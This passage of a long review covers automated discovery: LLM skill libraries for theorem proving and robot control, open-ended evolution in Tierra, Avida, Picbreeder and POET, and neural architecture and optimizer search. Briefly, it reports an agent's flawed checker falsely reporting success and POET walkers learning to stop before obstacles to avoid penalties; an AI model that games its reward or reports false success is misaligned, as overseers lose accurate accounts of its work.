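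LEGO-Prover could add a lemma to its library once Isabelle had verified it, even if the lemma did not shorten or improve anything else. DreamCoder would have rejected a lemma that was useful in only one proof.

*LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) repeated the analysis with newer models and this time found no lemma reused word for word, and no evidence that the system adapted the same lemma for several proofs. It also compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that asks a model for the formal proof directly. Each LEGO-Prover attempt costs about six times as much, or 14 times with o3-mini, because LEGO-Prover runs other processes to build its library.

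| Model and share of the test problems | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With equal attempts, the library seems to help the two stronger models. At equal cost, the advantage disappears.

More recent evidence from robotics is quite different. *SEAR* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) had language models write control programs for simulated robot arms on 330 tasks in five families. After each task, the agent saved skills and notes from its best program in a library. The study compared these runs with runs that had the same time per task but started every task with an empty library, and repeated each condition three times.

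This time the models did reuse their code. During the first half of RoboLab, the hardest family, Claude Opus 5 imported 202 different skills a total of 660 times over three runs. About half of its programs there used skills written for a different simulator. One skill, for gripping a bowl by its rim because the bowl was wider than the gripper, appeared in 66 later programs.

The benefit of a library depended on the model and the tasks. Where a model succeeded between 30% and 80% of the time without one, a library added an average of 12.0 percentage points to its success rate. Above 80% it added only 0.9 points, because there was little left to gain. Below 30% it added 3.0 points, because weak models seldom reused what they had saved. On RoboLab, a library raised the success rate of the model Kimi-k3 from 30.1% to 51.9%.

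The contents of the library mattered too. GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% on RoboLab with no library, 42.4% with its own, and 60.6% with the one Opus wrote. Its own library consisted mostly of recipes for locating objects, and it tended to reuse distances and thresholds that didn't fit the new scene. *SoK* (2026), a survey of stored skills for language-model agents, likewise reports a case study in which curated skills outperformed those that agents generated themselves.

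The contrast with LEGO-Prover could arise because the models are much newer, because robot tasks share movements such as grasping, or because the skills came from programs the agents had already tried out. Wang and colleagues' experiments don't separate these explanations. They pass the test for accumulation, since removing the earlier finds makes later success less likely within the same time. They don't show an agent revising its own method of improvement, because people wrote the system that ran the sessions and saved the skills.

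Another test shows how much success depends on having the right parts. Opus practised in RoboLab scenes without knowing the tasks and wrote one general program, which Wang and colleagues tested in scenes Opus had never explored. The program succeeded 52% of the time on tasks that needed only routines Opus had already got working elsewhere, but 1% of the time on tasks that needed a routine Opus had never got working, such as taking an object out of a container.

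A stored part can also keep doing harm after passing its first test. During another practice run, Opus wrote a program to check whether it had placed an object correctly, and calibrated it on 16 attempts. Three of those attempts failed, and in all three the object happened not to have moved. The checker later reported success 699 times and was wrong in 91% of those cases. In 637 of them, the robot stopped without trying another grasp. Opus had recorded the checker's result in its notes as a fact, so the error carried over to every later session. That run scored 4.6%, while two runs with the same set-up but no checker scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

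## Open-ended evolution in simulated worlds, 1990 to 2026

People supplied Arthur and Polak's list of needs and DreamCoder's tasks, and a search that has met every need on its list has no further goal. Biological evolution has no such list. Since about 1990, researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software and other artificial media, have tried to build worlds in which evolution keeps producing new problems along with new solutions. They call this open-ended evolution. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers still do not fully agree on how to define it.

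### Two definitions

Artificial life researchers usually call a system open-ended if it keeps producing useful novelty. In the 1990s, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed activity statistics to measure this. The statistics track components, which can be species, genes or anything else that offspring inherit. At each time step, a component's activity increases by its number of copies. Some components last by luck, so researchers subtract the activity expected without selection, estimated for example from a parallel run with random births and deaths. If a species has 100 copies for 50 steps, its activity is 5,000. If a typical species in the random run reaches 1,500, the remaining 3,500 counts as adaptive.

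*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) states the resulting test, which requires that new adaptive activity always be positive and that either the number of components or their average accumulated activity grow without bound. According to *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, the fossil record since the Cambrian passed, but none of the artificial-life models Bedau tested did, including Holland's Echo. A finite record can't prove unbounded growth, so passing shows only that growth had not stopped by the end of the record.

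Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the term by what an observer can predict. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the system's T-th product after seeing the first t. The system is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with

$$E[\ell(t,T')] > E[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that something harder to predict is always still to come. It is learnable if a longer history always helps, meaning that for t < t′ < T,

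$$E[\ell(t',T)] < E[\ell(t,T)].$$

An open-ended system must be both novel and learnable to an observer. A television showing random static isn't novel, because the observer soon learns that it is static and has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, it isn't learnable, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

The two definitions can disagree in either direction. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended for human observers because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. If strategies are the components, AlphaGo would probably fail the activity test, because each strategy is soon replaced and the number in use doesn't grow. The reverse could happen if hosts escaped parasites by changing a long random password.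 Each new password would spread because it protects its owner, so it would count as adaptive activity, and in a growing world the number of passwords could keep growing too. But an observer who knows that the passwords are random would learn nothing from seeing more of them, so the system wouldn't be open-ended by Hughes and colleagues' definition.

### Tierra

Tom Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wanted evolution without a fitness function. He argued in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) that selection by fixed criteria can never be as creative as natural selection, because it doesn't let creatures invent their own ways to succeed. Ray's world, Tierra, was a block of computer memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Programs in it competed for memory and processor time, and those that copied themselves well became common.

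Ray supplied the ancestor, a hand-written program of 80 instructions that could copy itself, whereas later experiments obtained self-replicators from random code. He also designed the machine language so that programs could survive mutation. In ordinary machine code, almost any random change breaks a program, partly because instructions contain exact numerical addresses. Tierra's language had only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses. To jump to another piece of code, a program gave a short pattern, and the system searched outward through memory for the nearest match. A program could write only in its own block of memory, but it could run code belonging to other programs.

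Parasites arose through this addressing system. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marked the start of the copying routine and 1110 marked the end of the whole program. A one-bit mutation could turn the first pattern into the second. The mutant measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and copied only those 45 into its offspring. The offspring had no copying routine, but it could search for a neighbour's and run it. With only 45 instructions to copy, it could reproduce faster than its host.

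Hosts then evolved defences. Ray (1995) describes a hyper-parasite that differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite ran the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returned control. It also replaced the location and length stored in the parasite's processor with those of the hyper-parasite, so the parasite's processor time was used to copy the hyper-parasite. Later, programs evolved that could reproduce only in groups, followed by cheats that exploited those groups.

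Ray called this open-ended evolution in 1991, but Tierra did not pass Bedau's test. The activity statistics don't explain why Tierra's evolution levelled off. One plausible reason is that the only resources were memory and processor time, so once programs copied themselves efficiently, any new problem had to come from other programs. When all programs get equal processor time, selection also favours short ones, which removes spare code that might have evolved into something more complex.

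### Avida and the EQU experiment

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown built Avida in 1993 as a more controlled successor to Tierra. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, they added bonus processor time for programs that perform useful computations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used these bonuses to study how a complex function evolves.

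The function, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The language had 26 instructions, and NAND was the only logical one. EQU needs at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. Each population started from a hand-written ancestor with 50 instructions, 15 that handled copying and 35 that did nothing.

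Eight functions simpler than EQU also earned rewards. NOT and NAND each doubled a program's processor time, the other six multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16 depending on their difficulty, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The rewards multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine functions ran about 33 million times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

| Functions that earned rewards | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
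|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more distinct programs, on average 21.5 million versus 12.2 million when all functions earned rewards. EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two simpler functions went unrewarded, but populations did need some simpler functions to be worth keeping, as in Arthur and Polak's search for adders.

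In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced step by step, EQU appeared after 111 genetic changes. The first program to perform it had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Simpler functions also used 22 of those 35. The mutation just before EQU had knocked out NAND and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the successful program, EQU disappeared, so a search that rejected every mutation that lowered fitness would have missed this path.

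Avida's programs reproduced without crossover, so each lineage had to build EQU from parts that had evolved within that lineage. The experiment therefore supports the idea that complex solutions reuse simpler ones, but not Holland's claim that crossover brings the parts together.

In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) removed the graded rewards and added parasites. A host could obtain resources by performing any of the nine functions, and harder functions yielded no more than easier ones. A parasite could infect a host only if both performed the same function, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without.

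The parasites made a difference because they kept the ability to attack old functions. Many performed four or five functions, so a host could seldom escape by returning to a function it had used before, and most of those it hadn't used were harder. When the researchers kept only one parasite type at each step, hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites. Hosts facing a frozen set of parasites became more complex, but less so than hosts whose parasites kept evolving. Coevolution therefore replaced the researchers' graded rewards with pressure from inside the world. But the researchers still supplied the rule for infection and the nine functions, none of which was harder than EQU.

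### When the objective misleads

Rewarding only EQU gives a search no sign that it is getting closer. An objective can also lead a search in the wrong direction. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze with dead ends near the exit. When they scored each network by how close to the exit its robot finished, the population gathered in the dead ends, because the route to the exit first leads away from it.

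Their alternative, novelty search, scored a robot by the average distance from its finishing point to the nearest finishing points of other robots, including an archive of earlier ones. The score did not depend on how close the robot came to the exit. Once many robots had finished in a dead end, another that finished there scored poorly, so selection favoured robots that reached new places. In results published in 2011, novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, while the search that rewarded closeness to the exit solved it in three.

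Novelty search needs a measure of how behaviors differ, and people choose that measure. A robot's final position works well in a closed maze, because robots that keep reaching new places must eventually reach the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened part of the outer wall, robots could find endless new positions outside, and novelty search seldom solved the maze.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes Picbreeder, a website opened in 2008 where users evolved images by selecting the ones they liked. Users saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents, and got a new set of variants. They could publish the results for others to continue from. A small neural network drew each image by computing a colour from each pixel's position. The evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, started with simple networks and gradually added neurons and connections.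 The designers supplied units that computed functions such as sine waves and bell curves, which make repetition and symmetry easy to draw.

Users found recognizable skulls, butterflies and cars, often through images that looked nothing like them. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces one car back through a frog, an eye and a face. Selecting images for their resemblance to a car would not have favored the face.

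In 2011, Brian Woolley and Stanley made images that Picbreeder users had discovered into explicit targets for NEAT. Earle and colleagues cite this as a case where single-objective evolution failed even though networks that draw the targets were known to exist. Kumar and colleagues report that the networks evolved towards targets had many more neurons and connections than the originals.

Some objective-driven search does succeed, however. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, can reproduce Picbreeder images almost exactly if the network is suitable. Kumar and colleagues found that it failed on the irregular networks NEAT had grown but succeeded after they rearranged those networks into regular layers. Searching directly for an image is therefore possible if someone supplies the architecture, whereas NEAT had to find its own.

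### Same picture, different network

Kumar and colleagues compared the Picbreeder skull network with one they trained by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The outputs looked identical, but the hidden units were very different. Each unit has a value for every pixel, so its activity can be displayed as an image. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the later layers, and separate units handled features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, most units showed irregular patches, and symmetry appeared only in the final output.

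The researchers then changed one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, some changes widened the mouth or closed an eye, and the result was still a skull. In the trained network, the changes distorted the image without producing meaningful variations. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation, in which one concept is split among disconnected parts and concepts that should be independent affect one another. They suggest that open-ended search avoids this because it finds basic regularities first and elaborates on them, much as Holland expected large blocks to grow from smaller ones.

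The comparison covers three images in detail, and the networks it compares differ in several ways. The Picbreeder network grew from a small one and followed human choices, while the trained network had a fixed size and a single target. The choice of target also favours Picbreeder, because each image came from a compact, orderly network that Picbreeder had already found. Woolley and Stanley also used NEAT, and their networks didn't stay compact, which suggests that NEAT alone isn't the explanation.

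Kumar and colleagues extend the hypothesis to large language models, where the evidence is less direct. GPT-3, for example, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, as if it used a different procedure for each. GPT-4 gets both right, but Kumar and colleagues argue that a model can answer correctly and still have fractured representations, as the trained skull network does. If so, tests of behaviour can't settle the question. Nick Cammarata, in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (October 2026), estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function. That is evidence against widespread entanglement, but the same concept could still be split among many such neurons.

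Two responses in 2026 tested whether gradient descent can find orderly networks. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of a Picbreeder network, randomized its other weights and retrained it. Many of its hidden units became symmetric. They also trained dense networks and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others, cutting one network from 5,477 weights to 343. This also produced a partly orderly network, but only near a certain depth, which varied by image. Three standard pruning methods that kept the same number of weights scored zero on their test, in which a vision-language model judged whether the image was still recognizable after one weight changed.

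The other response, *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), came from a team that included Lehman and Stanley, two of Kumar's co-authors. It added a second network whose task is to compress the first network's activity and then reconstruct it. The first network must draw the image while keeping its activity easy to reconstruct. On the butterfly image, this made the hidden units clearly more regular, though not from every random starting point.

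They also tested the method on division modulo 97, a task on which a small transformer quickly memorizes its training problems but solves new ones only much later. The best version cut the median number of training steps needed to solve new problems from 98,000 to 8,000, although each step also included training the second network. These results make it unlikely that an orderly network requires open-ended search. However, the researchers did learn from Picbreeder what kind of order to aim for, and its users had supplied much of that order by choosing symmetrical images.

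### Archives and invented obstacles

Novelty search can fill its archive with behaviours that are new but useless. Quality-diversity algorithms look for many different solutions and try to make each one good. The best-known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The user chooses a few features that describe a candidate's behaviour and divides the range of each feature into cells.

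1. It generates some random candidates, measures their score and features, and puts each in the matching cell.
2. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a variant of the candidate there.
3. It measures the variant's score and features.
4. It stores the variant if the matching cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate, and otherwise discards it.
5. It returns to step 2.

MAP-Elites can solve the five-bit trap, where a hill climber that flips one bit at a time gets stuck at 00000 and never reaches the best string, 11111. If MAP-Elites has a cell for each number of ones, it stores 00001 despite its lower score, because the cell for strings with a single one is empty. It then fills the cells for two, three and four ones in the same way, and one more flip gives 11111.

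The user supplied a path through the trap by choosing the number of ones as the feature. If the cells instead recorded only whether the first bit was 1, a search that started at 00000 would store 10000 and get no further by flipping one bit at a time.

In robotics, useful features are sometimes easier to guess. Antoine Cully and colleagues described the gaits of a six-legged robot by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They used MAP-Elites to build an archive of about 13,000 gaits in simulation. After damage to a leg, the robot could search the archive for a gait that still worked, usually finding one in under two minutes. Later systems likewise keep old coding agents in an archive because they may become useful.

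Unlike MAP-Elites, which works on a fixed problem, POET, introduced by Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley in 2019, also generates problems. It trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. It periodically alters existing courses to make new ones, and keeps those that are unlike earlier courses and neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tries walkers on each other's courses, and replaces a course's current walker if another does better there.

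To test whether these detours mattered, the researchers used the same learning method to train new walkers directly on hard courses that POET had created and solved. The new walkers got stuck, and some learned to stop in front of an obstacle because they lost points for falling. The researchers also tried a sequence of courses that became steadily more like the target, but this failed for the hardest targets.

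The test shows that some problems are much easier to solve by way of other problems that a direct curriculum would leave out. But POET had already solved the courses used in the test, so the result doesn't show that it can solve a hard course that someone else picks.

The first version of POET encoded each course as only a few numbers, such as the width of the gaps, and it eventually ran short of new courses. In 2020 the researchers used small networks like Picbreeder's to generate the terrain instead. The number of new courses that the system both created and solved grew more slowly over time with the old encoding, but was still rising with the new one when the run ended. The limit had therefore come at least partly from the encoding. The walker's body and the simulated physics stayed fixed in both versions.

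### Models as judges, and the problem of levelling off

Larger systems have met similar limits. Google DeepMind's AdA learned in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks, and an automatic curriculum chose the tasks AdA could learn most from. Hughes and colleagues report that its novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They attribute this to the limited range of tasks and size of the network, and describe AdA as open-ended only until then. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) likewise says that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity.

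Hughes and colleagues thought that models trained on human data could help, because they capture what people find interesting and could discard the endless trivial variations that a formula for novelty would accept. Earle and colleagues tested this by rebuilding Picbreeder with vision-language models as the users. The models chose parents, published and titled images, and rated one another's work. Each run had 2,000 sessions, most of them with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

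With the default settings, the models published dozens of slight variations on the same few images, such as foxes and fishbones. On a measure of visual variety, the models' archive scored 0.614, compared with 0.612 for random choices and 0.681 for the human archive. The models found more recognizable objects than random choice did. They also kept choosing the same images as parents, even when the researchers randomized some of the models' other choices.

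Giving a model more memory of its session didn't reliably help. When it was given ten earlier steps, several runs filled up with near-identical images of soda cans seen from above. Assigning 1,000 different personalities worked better and raised visual spread to 0.665. On a second measure, based on written descriptions of the images, these archives scored 0.734, slightly above the human score of 0.730. But 10% to 20% of their images were noisy patterns that depicted nothing, and Earle and colleagues suspect that the model that wrote the descriptions got these wrong.

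Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro in this test and was more prone to keep refining single images, though later models may do better. Recognizing an interesting picture seems to be a different skill from keeping a collection varied over thousands of choices. The simulated personalities also all came from one model, unlike Picbreeder's many users, who had different tastes.

Earle and colleagues conclude that credible open-endedness in artificial systems is still an open problem. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious about their archive of self-modifying agents, whose gains on fixed benchmarks do not show that the agents can improve without limit.

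## Neural architecture and algorithm search from hand-chosen parts, 2017 to 2025

POET ran short of new courses partly because people had designed its encoding, which limited the courses it could describe. Searches for better machine-learning systems also start from parts that people choose, and researchers have measured how much those parts contribute. Most of this work concerns neural architecture search, in which a program chooses a neural network's layers, their sizes and the connections between them.

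The designers of an architecture search first list the operations that a layer may perform. Many then have the program design only a small module, called a cell, and repeat it to build the whole network. A controller (a second network that proposes designs), evolution or gradient descent picks the candidates. Because training a large network takes days, most searches train small versions of the candidates for a short time, score those, and enlarge only the best.

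### Two early searches

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used a controller that chooses an architecture step by step. The program builds the network, trains it and measures its accuracy on held-out data. Reinforcement learning then makes the controller more likely to repeat choices that led to high accuracy.

Their first task was CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Every layer was a convolution, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. For each layer, the controller chose a filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64, and which earlier layers to take input from. These choices allow 64 kinds of layer and about 10<sup>27</sup> networks of 15 layers, not counting the connections. But all of them are convolutional networks with the same activation function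 and normalization, a design that people had already found to work well on images.

With these choices the best network had an error rate of 5.50%. When the controller also chose how far each filter moves between positions, the search space grew and the error rose to 6.01%. Zoph and Le then allowed two pooling layers, which shrink the image, at positions they had picked themselves, and had the controller design blocks of three layers at a time. The error fell to 4.47%. Finally, they added 40 filters to every layer by hand and reached 3.65%, compared with 3.46% for the best network designed by people. The controller had tried 12,800 architectures, and *Neural Architecture Search*, a 2023 survey, reports that the search used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for two weeks.

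A second search designed a recurrent cell, the unit that a language model of that period applied to each word in turn. Each step in the cell could add or multiply two inputs and apply one of four activation functions, which gave about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible cells. Zoph and Le also built in memory variables copied from the LSTM, the standard hand-designed cell. The first few steps of the best cell resembled an LSTM. A model using this cell scored a perplexity of 62.4 on the Penn Treebank, a collection of text, compared with 66.0 for the previous best model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

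Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, replaced the controller with evolution. Their networks stack two kinds of cell, one of which shrinks the image. A cell starts with two inputs and makes five new intermediate results. For each one, the search picks two existing results, applies an operation to each and adds the outputs. The eight operations are:

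- leaving the input unchanged
- separable convolutions of width 3, 5 or 7
- a dilated convolution of width 3
- a 1 × 7 convolution followed by a 7 × 1 convolution
- average pooling
- maximum pooling

The five steps can draw on 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 existing results, so the number of ways to fill in both cells is

$$\left(\prod_{i=2}^{6}(8i)^2\right)^2 \approx 3\times10^{29},$$

although many of these describe the same network. The search kept a population of 100. At each step it drew 25 candidates at random, copied the best one, and changed one operation or one connection in the copy. There was no crossover. It then removed the oldest candidate instead of the worst, because a network can score well through a lucky training run. Under this rule, a design lasts only if its copies keep scoring well when retrained.

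Each run trained 20,000 small networks on 450 GPUs for about a week. People then set the number of cells and filters for the full-size version. The result, AmoebaNet-A, reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and was the first evolved image classifier to beat hand-made designs on that dataset. In a comparison at similar sizes, AmoebaNet-A scored 82.8% and a network that reinforcement learning had found in the same search space scored 82.7%.

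### How good is a random architecture?

Two different searches had found almost equally good networks, so much of the networks' quality may have come from the search space they shared. Researchers can test this by choosing architectures from that space at random. Marius Lindauer and Frank Hutter, in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019), distinguish random sampling, which draws one architecture and returns it, from random search, which draws many, evaluates them and returns the best.

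Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested two versions of random search in the space used by DARTS, a leading method based on gradient descent. The first trained hundreds of random candidates and stopped the poor ones early. The second used weight sharing, a common technique in which all candidates use parts of one large set of weights, so each can be scored without separate training.

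| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, as reported by the developers of DARTS | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| DARTS | 55.7 | 2.76% |

The random search in the DARTS paper tried only 8 architectures on the first task and 24 on the second, while Li and Talwalkar's early-stopping version tried over 300 and over 700 with a similar amount of computing. Chance also affects these small differences. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the weight-sharing search on Penn Treebank with new random seeds, it scored 56.5 instead of 55.5. A hand-designed language model had already reached 54.4. Li and Talwalkar also found that none of 12 recent conference papers on new search methods gave enough information to reproduce its results exactly.

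In *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) ran DARTS, ENAS and NAO ten times each and compared the results with single randomly sampled architectures, an easier baseline to beat. On Penn Treebank, the random architectures averaged 60.1, ENAS 59.9, DARTS 60.6 and NAO 62.0. On CIFAR-10, all three methods beat the random average by less than half a percentage point.

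Part of the problem was how candidates were scored. Yu and colleagues separately trained all 32 cells in a small search space and found no correlation between their true ranking and the one from shared weights. They then gave two of the search methods, ENAS and NAO, true scores from NASBench-101, a published table of measured accuracies for 423,624 image-classification cells. The chance that the best of ten runs would beat the best of ten random draws rose from 7% to 90% for ENAS and from 62% to 92% for NAO. The search methods could therefore do better than chance with accurate scores, but scores from shared weights had not reliably identified good candidates. In a follow-up, *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS* (2021), Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann found that random search competes with complex methods when the shared weights are properly trained.

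Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, tried to measure what each component contributes. They ran eight methods on five image datasets and compared each with the average of random architectures from the same search space, trained the same way. The search did worse than the random average in 13 of the 40 comparisons. The largest gain was 2.87%, and no method gained more than 0.74% on CIFAR-10.

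They then took eight random architectures from the DARTS space and changed only the training recipe, for example by training longer or altering the training images in more ways. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by more than three percentage points. With the best recipe, the best of the eight reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result.

Searching this space could improve scores only slightly. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random architectures from it, and all scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. When they replaced the list of operations with a deliberately cruder one, scores dropped by only 0.18 points. They concluded that the hand-designed arrangement of cells mattered more than the operations the search put inside them.

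Architecture search can still help. Zoph and Le's search and the evolution of AmoebaNet both beat random search, and both trained every candidate separately. On NASBench-101, according to *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), random search averaged 93.66% after training 2,000 networks, compared with 94.18% for a perfect choice, so a better method could gain only about half a point. Random search remains competitive, as simple hill climbing was on the Royal Road. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), random search and the aging evolution used for AmoebaNet each won on three of six tasks.

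### Starting from high-school mathematics

Two years after AmoebaNet, Esteban Real led an attempt to search without ready-made layers. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, evolved whole learning algorithms from 65 mathematical operations of the kind taught by the end of high school. The operations act on single numbers, vectors and matrices. They include:

- arithmetic, absolute value, maximum and mean
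- sine, arctangent and a step function
- dot products, outer products and the product of a matrix and a vector
- random draws from normal and uniform distributions

The researchers left out derivatives and every concept specific to machine learning, but they fixed the frame of the program, which always has three functions.

| Function | When it runs | In a linear model | In the two-layer network that evolution found |
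|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Once, at the start | Set the learning rate | Set the learning rate and fill both layers with random weights |
| Predict | On each example, without the answer | Multiply each input by its weight and add up | Multiply the inputs by a matrix, replace negative results with 0, and combine them using a second set of weights |
| Learn | After each training prediction, with the answer | Adjust the weights to reduce the error | Trace the error back through both layers and adjust both sets of weights |

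For a linear model, Learn takes four instructions. Suppose both weights start at 0, the inputs are 1 and 2, the right answer is 3 and the learning rate is 0.1. The program subtracts the prediction, 0, from the answer to get an error of 3, then multiplies the error by the learning rate to get 0.3. It multiplies this by the inputs to get 0.3 and 0.6, and adds those to the weights. The next prediction for the same inputs is 1.5, which halves the error.

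Even this short program is hard to find by chance. When the researchers allowed only the necessary operations and fixed each function at the right length, only about one random program in ten million did better than their hand-designed linear model. Evolution succeeded five times as often per program tested, and its advantage grew on harder tasks. In the DARTS space, by contrast, almost any candidate is good.

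To test whether evolution could get from linear models to neural networks, the researchers used a two-layer "teacher" network to produce the right answers. When the search had only one task, the evolved program contained the teacher's weights as constants. With 100 tasks, each with different weights, constants no longer worked, and evolution found code that learned the weights by backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight in a network should change. The researchers still guided this search heavily by allowing only operations that a two-layer network uses, fixing the length of the program, and taking the answers from a network of the same form.

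The next experiment removed those restrictions. It started with empty programs, allowed 58 operations in Predict and in Learn, and used pairs of image classes from CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten digits. With 10,000 processes, each testing thousands of programs per second, a five-day run could try on the order of 10<sup>13</sup> programs. In 13 of 20 runs, the result beat a hand-designed two-layer network on new pairs of classes. The best program scored 84.06% on the full-size images, compared with 82.22% for the hand-designed network. The program added noise to its inputs, multiplied inputs together, rescaled its gradients to a fixed length, and made its final predictions with the sum of all the weights it had held during training. People had already invented versions of all these techniques, but none of them was in the list of operations.

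The tasks also affected what evolution found. Programs that gradually lowered the learning rate appeared in all 30 runs when training had to be short, and in 3 of 30 when it could run longer.

People still had to edit the evolved programs by hand. A program might set its learning rate to the product of two unrelated quantities because that happened to give a good value on the search tasks. The researchers found such lines and replaced them with tunable constants.

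The frame also limited what evolution could build. Programs processed one example at a time, so they couldn't express techniques that compare examples within a batch. They also had no loops or function calls, so evolution would have to discover each layer of a network separately, even if the layers were identical. Stored components such as "square" are meant to avoid this repetition. The search did accumulate its own earlier finds by mutating programs that already worked, but the researchers' first attempts to add crossover didn't help.

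### Lion

An optimizer is the part of a learning algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Chen and colleagues evolved programs for this part alone, starting from AdamW, the hand-designed optimizer that most large models used. The programs could also use a ready-made function for weighted averages, which optimizers usually use to track past gradients.

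The evolved program was more complicated than it needed to be. It applied an arcsine to the gradient, for example, and computed a hyperbolic cosine that it never used. It also divided a number by the square root of its own square, which leaves only the number's sign. Chen and colleagues removed the steps that made no difference and rewrote the rest as a short rule, Lion. With g for the current gradient, m for a running average of past gradients, w for the weights and η for the learning rate, the rule is

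$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big[\operatorname{sign}(0.9\,m + 0.1\,g) + \lambda w\big], \qquad m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,g,$$

where the term λw shrinks the weights slightly at every step. If m is 0.5 and g is −2, the mixture is 0.25, so the weight moves down by η. It would move by the same amount if the mixture were 250.

AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight and Lion keeps one. For a model with a billion weights, at four bytes per number, Lion uses 4 GB less memory.

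*Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) reports that Lion matched or beat Adam-family optimizers on several large language and image tasks. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers for language models, warns that an optimizer found on small tasks may not suit full-scale training, and recommends careful tests across model sizes. Chen and colleagues also treated the gap between small tasks and full-scale training as one of their main difficulties.

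The choice of primitives is still a problem for newer optimizer searches. According to *OPTScientist* (2026), searching over unrestricted code produces many invalid or fragile programs, while narrow search spaces yield only variants of known methods. That system uses a special-purpose language as a compromise, but people still choose what the language contains.

### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

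*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) also looks for an update rule, but its rule, DiscoRL, is a neural network, called the meta-network, rather than a program.

Hand-designed rules usually have an agent predict something specific, such as the total reward it can expect, and use the prediction to improve its behaviour. A DiscoRL agent outputs a policy, meaning the probability of each action, along with several predictions, some of which have no predefined meaning. The meta-network takes a stretch of the agent's experience as input and produces a target for each output, and the agent's network is updated to move its outputs towards those targets. An outer training loop adjusts the meta-network by gradient descent so that agents trained with its targets earn more reward.

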